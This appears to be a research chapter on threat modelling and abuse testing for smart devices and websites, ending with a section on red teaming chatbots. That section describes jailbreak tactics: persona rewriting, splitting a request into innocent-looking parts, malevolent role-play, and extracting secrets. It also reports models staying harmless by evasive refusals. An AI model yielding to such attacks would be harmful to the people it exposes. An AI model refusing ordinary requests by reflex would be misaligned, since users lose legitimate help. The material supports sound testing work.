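IBM's MISUSE method starts with what an abuser may intend to do: manipulate, isolate, spy, undermine, scare or embarrass. IBM developed it because ordinary threat models focus on threats to the company's assets, and a controlling partner has different aims from a hacker. "Isolate" is a useful addition to HARMS. An analyst looking for restrictions will ask whether a husband can lock his wife out of her phone, but one who also looks for isolation may notice that he could block only her sister's number. IBM defines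 each intention in a line but doesn't apply the method to a product, so it is hard to judge how much an analyst would find with it in practice.

Suppose a man keeps turning down the heating from his phone while his wife is at home. Under HARMS this is harassment, or manipulation if he tells her she must have done it herself. In Stephenson and colleagues' terms it is intended use, since people buy smart thermostats to change the temperature remotely. There is no hidden device to find and, as long as he lives there, no obvious reason to revoke his access. With MISUSE, an analyst would ask whether he wants to scare her or undermine her confidence. A record of every change, visible to both of them, would make it hard for him to make her doubt herself, but it wouldn't help if he just wants her to be cold and afraid, because she already knows he is doing it.

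### How common misuse is

Threat modellers need some idea of how often these things happen, or they may spend their time on laser attacks. Moh, Datta and colleagues, in *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices*, surveyed 483 people in the United States in July 2022, with a sample that roughly matched the population. They reported that 43% had experienced unauthorised use of one of their smart home devices in the previous five years. (The 224 people they counted would actually make 46%.)

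"Unauthorised" here includes any use without the owner's explicit permission. Most of these people described at least one case in which they had given permission implicitly, and the most common incident was someone using a device for entertainment. Only 110 people, or 23%, reported use with no permission at all. Among owners of smart speakers, 40% had experienced some unauthorised use, and 18% had experienced use with no permission at all.

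Moh and colleagues counted an incident as misuse if it made the owner uncomfortable or upset, and at least 19% of their sample had experienced one. The true figure may be higher, since each person described only one incident in detail. Most culprits were friends, relatives, housemates or others close to the owner, which supports the threat models in this section over those that begin with a remote hacker. The incidents ranged from a guest setting off a loud *Star Trek* alarm as a joke to a partner secretly watching someone through a doorbell camera and then speaking through it to frighten them.

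Owners reacted very differently to similar events. One wasn't much bothered that someone had changed their settings, while another felt violated and could no longer trust the person responsible. Their reactions depended on their relationship with that person, whether the act seemed deliberate, how sensitive the information was, whether they had known that the device could do such a thing, and how much lasting harm it did. An analyst can't learn most of this from a list of the device's features.

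The 19% is not an estimate of domestic abuse, because it includes pranks and accidents, and the survey left out phones and computers, which abusers in the German survey of women's shelters used most. Moh and colleagues also asked only about people who used someone else's device, so their survey would miss the hostile administrator whom Hutchings describes, such as a husband who listens to his wife through his own speaker. Figures from support services would overstate how common abuse through technology is in the general population, because they cover people who sought help for abuse. Slupska and Tanczer cite one such figure from the British charity Refuge, which found that 72% of the people it helped had experienced abuse through technology.

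### When the abuser is a state or an employer

Shostack now regrets implying that his four questions suit everyone. The "we" in them is the company, and he didn't see that as a problem while Microsoft was paying for the work. But people also have to live with systems they didn't help make and often can't refuse, such as traffic cameras, border security and software that screens job applications. For these people he proposes four different questions: what have they delivered, how will it hurt us, can we protect ourselves, and should we even use it?

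HARMS has a similar limitation, because most of its questions concern what one user of a product can do to another. Suppose a free weather app records each phone's location every ten minutes, keeps the records for a year and sells them without names. A government that wants to know who attended a demonstration could buy the records for the square where the crowd met, then look up where each of those phones is at night. For most phones that would be a home address, and it is usually easy to find a name from an address.

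The threat model should include people other than the protesters. The police may question a flatmate who lives at the same address, or a waiter who was working in a café on the square. Other people may hear about the arrests and stay away from the next demonstration. The government's power has limits, because it can't trace a protester who left her phone at home, and the records show where a phone was but not who carried it or why.

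An analyst using HARMS would probably find this threat in the surveillance category, by asking whether someone could use the system to spy on daily life. The other questions are less helpful. The ones about access concern users who let outsiders in, but here the company sells the records itself. Restriction in HARMS means losing the use of a device or some of its functions, whereas the protester may lose her job or her freedom.

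HARMS therefore needs several additions to cover harm to citizens. The analyst should list everyone who could get the data without being a user, including buyers, police with a court order and a future government with different aims. She should ask what the records reveal when combined, since one location on one afternoon is usually harmless. She should also include harms that happen outside the product, such as arrest or dismissal, and consider people who never installed the app. People who stay at home out of fear are harmed even if nobody looks at their records.

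Some of this is already in LINDDUN, a checklist of privacy threats that Turk and colleagues compare with their own. It includes linking separate pieces of data and identifying the person behind them, the two steps the government takes in the example. It also treats non-repudiation, the inability to deny having done something, as a threat, whereas in STRIDE the threat is that somebody could deny what they did. A forum moderator dealing with threatening messages needs proof of who sent them, but a protester is safer if nobody can prove she was in the square.

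Covering employers takes fewer additions, because an employer who issues phones to staff owns the devices, controls the settings and can read the logs, much like the husband who administers the speaker. The main difference is what the victim can do about it. Moh and colleagues cite research on nannies, who may be unable to object to cameras in an employer's house without risking their income. An analyst who finds that a worker could switch off the tracking should also ask what would happen to her if she did.

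HARMS is least suited to influence operations, which spread messages to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Such an operation could use the same location records to send everyone who had been in the square an advertisement falsely announcing that the next demonstration was cancelled. In HARMS, manipulation means controlling other users, for example by blackmail or false evidence, but each of these messages looks ordinary and has little effect on any one reader. The analyst would need to estimate how many people the operation could reach, how cheaply, and how soon anyone would notice.

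### Letting people at risk name the threats

In human-centred threat modelling, researchers find out which risks people see in their own lives and how they respond to them, whereas in all the methods so far, an expert imagines the threats. Usman and Zappala reviewed 78 papers on this kind of modelling in *SoK* and found four parts to the work: the context in which people live, the threats they perceive, the ways they protect themselves, and their reflections on whether those protections work and what should change. Most of the papers relied on interviews, though some used diaries or focus groups. Only 22 used the term "threat model".

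Context can change the whole threat model. Usman and Zappala describe a study of US political campaigns, where security came second to winning and most staff were busy and temporary. A company designing a security tool for such a campaign would be wrong to assume it had a permanent IT department. They also point out that Dari, Pashto and Urdu have no specific word for privacy, although their speakers may still have ideas about privacy and act on them.

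Galperin teaches software developers to start with the person at risk and ask what that person wants to protect, from whom, how likely they are to need to protect it, how bad it would be if they failed, and how much trouble they will go to. A woman who lives with her abuser may well answer the question about trouble differently from one who has left, even if they own the same phone.

Participatory threat modelling gives people at risk a larger role. *Participatory threat modelling* (2021) presents it as a feminist practice and describes community workshops in which participants defined their own threats, changed their defences and discussed the part cybersecurity played in their lives. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Reconfigure feminist action research in cybersecurity* describes ten months of such workshops, which also offered technical help. The organisers objected that security experts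 decide what counts as a threat and then present their own view of the world as objective. *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You* (Slupska, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes a later workshop that researchers held with migrant domestic workers. According to Usman and Zappala, the format helped the workers feel comfortable speaking openly about threats, harms and sources of safety.

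*Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on six workshops with 33 young women living alone in China, who described threats that an expert might leave out. The women worried about delivery drivers and other service workers who could get into their homes. They also feared extortion with deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos), and thought the extortionist might approach their parents instead of them. Other threats ranged from hidden cameras to the state's biometric systems. In their accounts, threats from individuals, companies and the state were connected, and a digital threat could quickly turn into physical violence.

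The women's defences also caused problems. Smart home devices helped them watch for intruders but created new risks to their privacy. Online communities gave them advice and support, but the platforms also showed them sensational stories that made them more anxious. A designer who had only a list of threats might recommend a camera without considering its privacy risks.

The method is difficult to carry out well. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who do this work. One problem is that people can't report threats they don't know about. One researcher had met participants who used smart TVs without realising they were connected to the internet. If a researcher explains the risk, participants may name it as a concern only because she brought it up, but if she stays vague, she may learn very little. One researcher asked participants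 what privacy meant to them and got almost no answer, even though they had just spent half an hour talking about behaviour that clearly had to do with privacy. Questions about specific problems in their community worked much better.

Finding the right people is also hard. Online recruitment attracts bots and scammers, but asking participants to prove who they are on camera can feel intrusive. Some researchers recruit through community organisations, which may hope for results that suit them. Others interview substitutes, such as case managers instead of migrants, or teachers and parents instead of children. This can spare vulnerable people a distressing interview, but a teacher can describe only what she has noticed or heard.

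Even a good set of interviews doesn't show how common a threat is. One researcher told Usman and colleagues that prevalence was hard to measure with all of a large technology company's data. Findings from one community may not apply to another, and researchers said that turning findings into changes was slow and uncertain. Many also found the research emotionally draining, especially when they had no useful advice for someone in serious danger.

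For a company, workshops can't replace a technical analysis. The protesters in the example could have said that they feared the police, but probably not that a weather app was selling their location. Some of the researchers buy the devices and examine how they behave, because much of the information online is out of date or superficial.

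## Testing a product by trying to abuse it

A threat model is partly guesswork. A designer may worry about an attack that the hardware makes impossible and overlook one that takes three taps in the app. To find out which attacks work, a company can ask people to try to harm someone with the product, under conditions in which nobody gets hurt.

Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, proposed something similar for abuse between partners. They wanted companies to hold safety reviews in which an engineer explores a new feature from an abuser's point of view and lists the ways to hurt a victim with it. They called such a review "a specialized form of penetration testing", and nine months before Soltani's talk they wrote of limiting a system's "abusability". Their example was an app that displays the user's recent locations on its welcome screen. An abuser who picks up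 the phone would learn a lot from that screen, while the owner, who already knows where she has been, would lose little if the locations were removed.

### How a session runs

In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) ran their sessions in three parts: a briefing, a period of exploration and a debriefing. A company that wants to act on the results also has to prepare the product beforehand and check the findings afterwards. Suppose the company makes a video doorbell and wants to know how a man could use it against his wife.

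1. Choose the state of the product and the accounts. A doorbell fresh from the box, with one account and no recordings, gives testers little to work with. The company could make the man the administrator and the woman an invited user, add two weeks of recordings, and then repeat the test with him living elsewhere.
2. Brief the testers on a role. The role needs a relationship, a motive and some limits, such as "you live with her, you think she is planning to leave, and you can't program". Another tester plays the woman and has her own phone, because the company also needs to know what she would notice. Everyone should hear what the session is about in advance and be free to leave.
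3. Let them explore. Testers say what they are thinking as they go, so an observer learns where each idea came from. They shouldn't see a list of known abuses yet, or they will just work through it.
4. Record every attempt, including the failures: which account the tester used, what steps they took, how long it took and what appeared on the other phone.
5. Check whether it works. Someone else repeats the attempt from a clean start. A tester may believe he has silenced the woman's notifications when he has only silenced his own.
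6. Debrief. The organisers ask which abuses seemed easiest, bring out the list of known abuses to see what the testers missed, reset the devices and ask how people are feeling.

*Stop Following Me!* (Turk and Hutchings, 2024), a study of item trackers, cites research that divides abusive relationships into three phases. At first the abuser has full access to the victim's devices, then the victim hides what she is doing while she breaks away, and finally the two live apart. A recording of a woman carrying two suitcases to a taxi matters most in the middle phase, and a company that tests its product only in a settled household could easily miss this risk.

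### Twenty-five people and some household devices

When Turk and Hutchings began *Spy-oT*, researchers knew a good deal about what abusers do with smart devices but much less about how abusers get the ideas. Turk and Hutchings held two two-hour events, one with 16 participants and the other with 9. They handed out internet-connected household devices and asked participants to think aloud as they worked out, on the spot, ways to use them for abuse.

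The participants found abuses in all five categories of the HARMS checklist. An abuser could harass someone with messages or by controlling things in the room, and could let other people into a system or force a way in. The abuser could restrict someone by giving her a guest account while keeping the administrator's, or by destroying the device. The abuser could also use calendars and logs to make her doubt her memory, and surveil her through cameras, microphones and the devices' histories. Turk and Hutchings concluded that makers need to redesign access control and logging in particular.

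Some participants had more technical ideas, and Turk and Hutchings explain why most of these failed. Participants couldn't load malicious software through a charging port that had no data line. Nobody could build a malicious app for a device that gave other software no official way to connect, and altering a copy of the maker's app takes a lot of skill. Reading a device's traffic with the network tool Wireshark would have required switching off the encryption in somebody else's app. Working out the shape of a room from sound would have taken several good microphones and a lot of time. The researchers dismissed as unrealistic a suggestion to disable a device with an electromagnetic pulse. They noted no obstacle to copying the tag that opens a smart lock, which may be why they say only that "most" of the technical attacks were out of reach.

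Participants had only two hours, and a determined person with a month might get further. More significantly, participants at every level of technical skill concentrated on non-technical attacks, and those who could have tried something harder evidently saw little need to.

Turk and Hutchings also counted how people discovered misuses:

| Way of discovering a misuse | As the first approach | At any stage |
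|---|---|---|
| Trying out the interface | 23 | 40 |
| Handling the physical device | 19 | 31 |
| Testing an idea they already had | 3 | 12 |

The slides that present the figures don't define what one count represents. It can't be one person, because the first column adds up to 45 and only 25 people took part. It might be one person working with one device, if most people tried about two devices each. That would fit the second column, where people could use several approaches but no number is higher than 45. Whatever the unit is, only 3 of the 45 first approaches (7%) started from an idea the participant already had.

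The instructions probably explain part of this result, since people told to "explore" an unfamiliar gadget will naturally begin by pressing buttons. The rise from 3 to 12 suggests that people formed theories about a device once they had seen what it could do. If so, a session that stops after twenty minutes would miss many of those theories.

### Bound by the interface or enabled by it

The "UI-bound adversary", which Slupska and Tanczer used in their threat model of a smart lock, comes from Freed and colleagues. They spoke to 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York and 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, and identified 27 types of attack. Most required only ordinary computing skills. For example, the abuser guessed a password or already owned the account.

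Freed and colleagues define a UI-bound adversary as an abuser who has logged in, or has forced the victim to log in for him. He has the same privileges as she does and stays within the product's normal screens. He doesn't exploit software flaws to gain more privileges or use forensic tools to recover hidden data. Freed and colleagues treat ready-made spyware as a separate problem because installing it, even when that's easy, goes beyond the normal screens.

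This definition describes what the abuser can't do. In Cambridge teaching slides, Turk and Hutchings ask whether abusers are really "bound" by the interface or enabled by it. Their functionality-enabled adversary gets ideas for abuse from a product's features and tends to choose those that are easy to carry out. For example, a man who has never thought of eavesdropping on his wife might open the speaker's app to change the volume, see a feature called Drop In and wonder what it does.

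With this change of model, testers don't need to be hackers, but they do need the real product with all of its menus, since a written description would leave out many of the details that give people ideas for abusing it. The time it takes to find an abuse is also a test result. If a tester finds one in four minutes, a jealous husband may well find it too, so the company has a reason to deal with it before one that took all afternoon.

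However, many real abusers seem to begin with a goal. The advertisements for spying equipment that Stephenson and colleagues found are presumably aimed at people who have already decided to spy. Turk and Hutchings cite research on internet forums about infidelity, where people look for advice on monitoring a partner. A company could cover both kinds of abuser by letting some testers explore freely and giving others a goal, such as finding out where a spouse was on Tuesday, and a web browser to search for ways to achieve it.

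Turk and Hutchings conclude from *Spy-oT* that most people discover misuses through interaction rather than by thinking them up. It would be natural to go further and say that exploration finds abuses that brainstorming misses, but *Spy-oT* had no group of people brainstorming about the same devices, so it can't show this. In fact, the volunteers found much the same kinds of abuse as Turk and colleagues did by applying the HARMS checklist to a smart speaker. (Turk and Hutchings took part in both projects, so one may have influenced the other.)

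There is better evidence for a more modest advantage of hands-on testing, that it quickly rules out bad ideas. For example, a tester with the device can check whether its charging port carries data at all, which could save a group from spending an hour discussing the threat of malicious software entering through it.

### A game of assassins

Testers can also try out the features meant to protect people. People attach coin-sized item trackers such as Apple's AirTag to their keys or bags, but stalkers hide them in other people's belongings. Makers responded with anti-stalking features, mainly phone scans for an unknown tracker moving with the phone's owner.

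To see whether people would use these features, Turk and Hutchings worked with the Assassins' Guild, a Cambridge student society whose members hunt each other with water pistols and pens labelled "knife". The game began in October 2022 and ran for eight weeks. Of the 372 people who signed up, 91 agreed to let other players track them. The researchers gave trackers to 40 of these 91, with eight people receiving each of five models. One model, a cheap key finder from Amazon, had no anti-stalking features and served as a control.

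The 91 players knew that somebody might track them, but not who, when or with which device. The researchers didn't tell them about the anti-stalking features, because they wanted to see what people would do unprompted. Players earned four times the usual points if they planted a tracker at least four hours before a "kill". They could track only people who had consented, and each tracker carried a code linking to instructions for switching it off, in case it ended up in a stranger's bag.

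Three players planted four trackers in all. Others complained that they couldn't get near a target's belongings in public without looking suspicious. One player used trackers for two kills. The first time, the player dropped a tracker into the side pocket of a passing target's bag, used the app to find which lecture theatre the target was in, and waited outside. The second time, the target had left a key in the door of their room, so the player attached a tracker to the keychain. Later the tracker was moving so fast that the target had to be on a bicycle, so the player went to the nearest bike rack. The player had never seen this target and was about to stab the wrong person, but first set off the tracker's alarm to find out who was carrying it.

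That alarm is meant to help owners find lost keys. An analyst with a checklist might well have listed the location updates as a danger, but would have been less likely to realize that someone could use the alarm to pick a stranger out of a crowd.

After the game, 19 people answered a survey. Ten hadn't looked for trackers, and nine had checked their bags, pockets or bicycle seats by hand. Only one had tried any anti-stalking apps, and nobody reported receiving an alert. Turk and Hutchings describe the anti-stalking features as little more than "security theatre". They reason that if technically minded students who know they may be tracked don't use them, ordinary people will use them even less.

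That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Most of the 91 didn't answer the survey. Turk and Hutchings acknowledge that with only four trackers planted, there was hardly anything to detect, so the lack of alerts doesn't show that the alerts fail. Some players reasonably explained that they didn't search because they had learned how hard it was to plant a tracker. A woman who is afraid of her former husband also has far more reason to look than a player who risks only losing a game. Some people clearly do look, since *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, 2024) drew on data from a tracker detection app with more than 200,000 active installations, along with a survey of 5,253 people.

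Turk and Hutchings ran a much simpler test in February 2023, and its results are more damaging to the makers. Three people, with an iPhone, a Samsung Galaxy and a Google Pixel, carried all five trackers through an ordinary day. The iPhone took 5 hours and 41 minutes to warn its owner about the AirTag, and it missed a Chipolo tracker that Apple's system is supposed to detect. On the Pixel, an independent app called AirGuard found the AirTag and a Tile tracker after 25 minutes. The Galaxy's owner ran more than ten miles with the trackers a few centimetres from the phone and received no warning all day. Samsung's app didn't detect Samsung's own tracker in any of the tests.

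They also measured how loud a tracker is when someone nearby triggers its sound to find it. An AirTag reached 86 decibels in the open but only 40 from inside a bag ten centimetres away. Background noise was 34 decibels, and normal speech is about 60. An AirTag also sounds by itself, but only after 8 to 24 hours away from its owner's phone. If a man lives with the woman he is tracking, this alert may never sound, because the tracker comes back within range of his phone every evening.

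The game involved only three people on one day, and its timings are now old. Apple and Google published a draft standard for detecting unwanted trackers in May 2023, and Google has since turned on background scanning for Android users by default. The game also could not show what people do after an alert arrives. *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, by Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues, has since evaluated that stage, covering both Apple's notifications and its tools for locating the tracker.

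### Leaving a website in a hurry

Many websites for survivors of domestic abuse have a quick exit button, which a visitor can press if the abuser walks into the room. The UK Ministry of Justice developed one after a staff member noticed in March 2020 that people seeking legal aid because of domestic abuse could be at risk while using its service. According to MoJ Digital's *Trauma-Informed Design* (2023), an expert who worked with survivors helped the team work out that visitors needed a way to hide what they were reading.

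*Click Here to Exit* (Turk and Hutchings, 2023) examined the exit buttons and other escape mechanisms on 323 mobile and 404 desktop sites for security and ease of use. Most buttons replaced the page with another site. Some also opened extra tabs, and some removed the page from the browser's history. Two common faults were cookie notices that covered the button and buttons that disappeared when the visitor scrolled down.

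A designer who checks the page on an office computer could miss both faults because they accepted the cookies months ago and have no reason to scroll. A survivor on her first visit would see the cookie notice, and she may be halfway down the page when she hears someone at the door. Here again, the starting state a tester chooses largely determines what they find.

Other weaknesses show up only when somebody plays the abuser. Hutchings wrote in 2026 that with many quick exit buttons, an abuser could easily discover which site the survivor was trying to hide. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's button replaces the page with Google's homepage, but its *Quick Exit Button* warns that someone can still see the original page by pressing the back button, and that the page stays in the browsing history. Two testers could find this out in a minute if one read a page and pressed the exit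 button, and the other then picked up the phone, pressed "back" and opened the history.

The warning is accurate, but it is hard for a frightened visitor to follow, because she has to read it before she needs the button and then delete her history as well. Inspecting websites, even several hundred of them, can't show how many people manage that.

### Imagining the harm instead

A team can look for ways to abuse a product without using it, which is the only option before the product exists. In *Design for Safety* (2021), the designer Eva PenzeyMoog describes a five-step Process for Inclusive Safety. The team researches how people have abused similar products, writes profiles of a likely abuser and a likely survivor, brainstorms problems, designs solutions and tests the result. The Black Mirror brainstorms that Web Directions promoted would fit into the third step.

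PenzeyMoog's process relies only partly on imagination. It starts from known cases, and in the last step testers take on the two profiles, trying to do harm as the abuser and to notice and stop it as the survivor. A team that is short of time can easily hold the brainstorm and skip the rest, since brainstorming takes only an afternoon.

There is little evidence that such brainstorms find real abuses. A good test would give designers a product whose recorded abuses they don't know about, then count how many of those abuses they predict and how many of their other predictions could actually happen. The researchers' checklist analysis of the smart speaker is encouraging because it included eavesdropping through drop-in features, which people have really done. But those researchers study domestic abuse professionally. A product team that has never met a survivor may do worse, and a session modelled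 on a television drama might also lead it to focus on spectacular disasters and overlook everyday abuses, such as a husband reading the phone bill.

Workshops with people at risk draw more on experience than on imagination. He and colleagues started each of their workshops in China with open-ended questions and brought in technology only later, which helps to separate fears the women already had from those the researchers suggested. But the workshop guide explicitly covered deepfakes, so asking about them may have prompted some of the women's fear of extortion with deepfakes.

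Testers can imagine harms that they can't reproduce, such as damage to an election. In a workshop, they can work through step by step how fake accounts might cause that damage, as long as somebody later checks the parts that can be tested, such as how many accounts one person can open in an hour.

### What volunteers cannot act out

Volunteers in a test have no grudge against the person playing the victim and know that no one will be hurt, which affects the abuses they try. The assassins worried about attracting the real police. They also often barely knew the people they hunted. Turk and Hutchings note that the vast majority of reported tracker misuse comes from domestic abuse, where the abuser can reach the victim's belongings at any time. One of the game's clearest findings, that trackers are hard to plant, therefore applies mainly to strangers.

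Test sessions also leave out most of the couple's life. Survivors told Freed and colleagues about partners who put the whole family on one phone contract and so got records of every call. In at least ten cases, the abuser gave a device to a child he had with the survivor. One case manager described a woman who had more than 25 strangers ringing her doorbell every night because her abuser had sent them there for sex. A tester alone with a video doorbell for two hours would be unlikely to think of that, even though the doorbell is relevant to the abuse.

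Some abuse also makes sense only to the two people involved. Freed and colleagues point out that a message can look harmless to outsiders because its threat depends on something the couple share. If a man sends his former wife a photograph of a café, an observer would see only a café, but she may recognise it as the place where she met her lawyer that morning.

Long-term coercion is the hardest thing to reproduce, and no ethics committee would allow a serious attempt. A company can still stage its results. The organisers can give the wife's PIN to the tester who plays the husband, so nobody has to threaten the tester who plays the wife to get it. They can also give him the administrator's account and a month of her location history, as if he had been controlling her for some time.

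Her fear is much harder to reproduce. A tester who finds spyware on her phone will delete it and report that the problem is solved. Cutting off a real abuser's access can be dangerous, so Freed and colleagues suggest tools that would let a victim choose what he sees, for example by continuing to send him harmless data. The record of a session should therefore include what appears on the husband's phone each time his wife protects herself. Someone who works with survivors should read that record before the company decides that a protection works.

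## Red teaming AI systems for social harms

Chatbot users can type anything, so a tester can't try every input the way they could try every menu of a video doorbell in an afternoon. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic and calls the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded".

Testers learn very little from one refusal, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a request that fails once may succeed on the second try. In January 2026, experts in Singapore attacked simulated AI apps that held secret information. Identical prompts drew out the secret in some cases and failed in others, according to the *Challenge Report* (2026) from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

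An answer may also cause harm because of how somebody uses it, even if nobody would object to the text. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that evaluators should examine what a system can produce, how people use it and how it affects society. For misinformation, a test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether anyone believes the errors depends on who reads them and whether the product marks its output as AI-generated. The effect on public knowledge also depends on factors such as whether people have access to fact-checkers.

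### A request to find a former partner

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot, "My ex moved away in the spring. How can I find out where she lives now?" He might send this same message because he has heard that she is seriously ill and he wants to help, or because he wants to wait outside her door. A woman who has left a violent husband might ask the same question about him so that she can stay away from his part of town.

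Hutchings's point that software can't detect intent also applies to chatbots. A chatbot can ask the man why he wants to know, but if he is a stalker, he can lie.

A model that refuses everyone who asks for a person's address fails the worried man and the frightened woman, but one that helps everyone will sometimes help a stalker. Ganguli and colleagues noticed this tension in their own models, which could be harmless simply by being unhelpful. The model can avoid guessing who is asking by suggesting ways to make contact that let the person being sought decide whether to respond, such as a message through a relative or a lawyer. The worried man loses little by this, and the stalker gets no address. It helps the frightened woman less, since she is avoiding her former husband and doesn't want him to know that she asked. The number of a domestic abuse service that can help her plan might be more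 useful to her.

A red team should test the request in several forms, because it would learn little from a single attempt. It should send the request on its own, send it again after the man has mentioned a court order, and split it into smaller questions that look innocent, such as which town a photograph shows.

The results will depend on what the system can do. A chatbot without internet access can only describe how people search for each other. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, could search the web for her address and, if it had access to his email account, write to her. Its final reply might just be "Done", so testers need a record of what it did as well as what it wrote.

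### From a written rule to a retest

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for such tests in enough detail for others to copy. The team used it at Google DeepMind mainly to look for hate speech and stereotypes, but with a few changes it would also work for testing the request about the former partner.

The company first needs a harm policy, a set of written rules for what the model must not do. A rule such as "Don't help stalkers" is too vague because testers can't tell who is a stalker. A usable rule might be that the model must not find a private person's home address without that person's consent. The company also has to decide whether general advice, such as how to search public records, breaks the rule.

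Each tester then gets a role and a goal. In STAR, a program fills in a template with up to five items: the rule to break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. A tester might get the rule on home addresses, medium pressure and "information search", and choose moving house as the topic. For stalking, it would be worth adding the motive as a sixth item, so that some testers play the worried man and the company can see what he loses because of the rule. But Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five items, and they warn that testers can keep only a limited number of instructions in mind.

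The tester now talks to the model. STAR encouraged conversations of 10 to 15 turns, and the average was about 16. After a refusal, the tester playing the former husband might say that he is worried about her health, or ask something narrower. In Anthropic's exercise, the model gave two answers at each turn and the tester picked the more harmful one, so each turn gave the tester two chances to catch a bad answer.

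Afterwards the tester notes whether the model broke the rule, and two other people read the conversation. In STAR they rated it on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. Doctors and other medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. To judge conversations about stalking, a company would want somebody who has worked with survivors.

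Then the company changes the model and tests it again. It should repeat each conversation several times, because the answers vary, and include harmless requests to check whether the model has started refusing them. Anthropic's exercise shows why the harmless requests are needed. The type of model that testers found hardest to attack wrote 16 answers to each message and showed only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often stayed harmless by being evasive.

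### Letting a model write the prompts

Human testers are slow and expensive. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000 in total, and engineering and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold. Many researchers therefore use a language model to write the attacks. Usually it rewrites each prompt in a "seed" list in many ways, for example by combining a type of harm with a style of attack such as misspelling. A second model classifies the tested system's answers as safe or unsafe.

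Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, added personas to this process. They wrote four: a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The attacking model rewrote each prompt as one of these people might phrase it. In other runs, it invented a persona to suit the prompt. The researchers used up to 150 seed prompts on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, all of which now have successors. With personas, a larger share of attacks succeeded than with RainbowPlus, an established automated method, and the prompts were no less varied. The gain depended on the persona and how the researchers used it.

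In the former partner example, such a program could write a thousand versions of the request overnight, in the voice of a worried friend, a debt collector or a private detective, and repeat this after every update to the model. No human team could keep up that pace. The program also spares people from reading the answers.

A program that rewrites listed prompts will tend to find new versions of harms that somebody has already listed. The judge is another weak point. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote the prompts, judged the answers, and was one of the six targets. A judge that looks for unsafe text may well approve a friendly explanation of how to find an old acquaintance.

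The personas are also only a model's imitation of what a strategist or a yoga instructor would write. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and built a second version in which people write the personas and edit the prompts. Eleven professionals who tried it found its suggestions useful for thinking of new attacks, even when they didn't follow them closely. Weidinger and colleagues propose a similar division of labour in *STAR*, with programs searching through large numbers of prompts while people decide which harms to look for and judge the difficult cases.

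### Crowdworkers, conference visitors and matched testers

What a human red team finds depends largely on who is in it. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Anthropic told them to "make the AI behave badly" and let them choose the topics. They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types.

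Models trained with human feedback (people's judgments of which answers are better) became harder to attack as they got larger, according to a scoring model's ratings. Other types of model showed no clear trend. Attacks most often concerned discrimination, hate speech and violence. Among the most common kinds of attack, requests for help with lying, cheating and similar behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because this harm is subtler. A man who wants help stalking a former partner can ask politely, so his request is closer to that group than to open hate speech.

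The open instructions led to an uneven search. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused one sentence and swapped in different groups of people, which made sense for Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a fixed sum per set of conversations. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's staff got offensive answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white and none was under 25, so the red team may have known little about how teenagers harass each other.

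In August 2023, DEF CON let its visitors red team large language models. The White House supported the event, and Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public assessment of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 17,469 conversations over two and a half days, with 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the figure in its title. Participants, including 220 community college students, competed for points in 21 challenges on eight models. The challenges covered false information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

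The 2,244 contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76% of those on faulty maths, 61% on false geography and 45% on false legal information. Getting a chatbot to break its rules was much harder than getting it to make mistakes. The percentages cover only attempts that people chose to submit, and there were more than six conversations for every submission. A wrong sum is also easy to recognise and prove in a few minutes at a conference, whereas harassment takes longer to set up and is harder to judge.

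The organisers changed the format in 2024. Participants all tested a single model and concentrated on how to report its flaws properly, instead of collecting one-off prompts that worked on several models, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

STAR used the detailed instructions described above, whereas Anthropic's were open. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. The researchers also recruited testers by race and gender. For half of the attacks on a demographic group, they chose a tester who belonged to it. Members of the group also judged most of these conversations, and outsiders judged some for comparison.

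Matching affected the judging. Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but that can't be right, because its table gives 41% for each of the two rules separately.) The gap was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but too small to be reliable for stereotypes. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Matching made no significant difference to the attacks' success rate, though group members may still have found different problems.

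The detailed instructions also showed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this.

Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of the three exercises with those of real conversations in which users had flagged an answer from a Google system as undesirable. The table shows a few of the 20 topics and their share of each sample.

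| Topic | Anthropic crowdworkers | DEF CON 2023 | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
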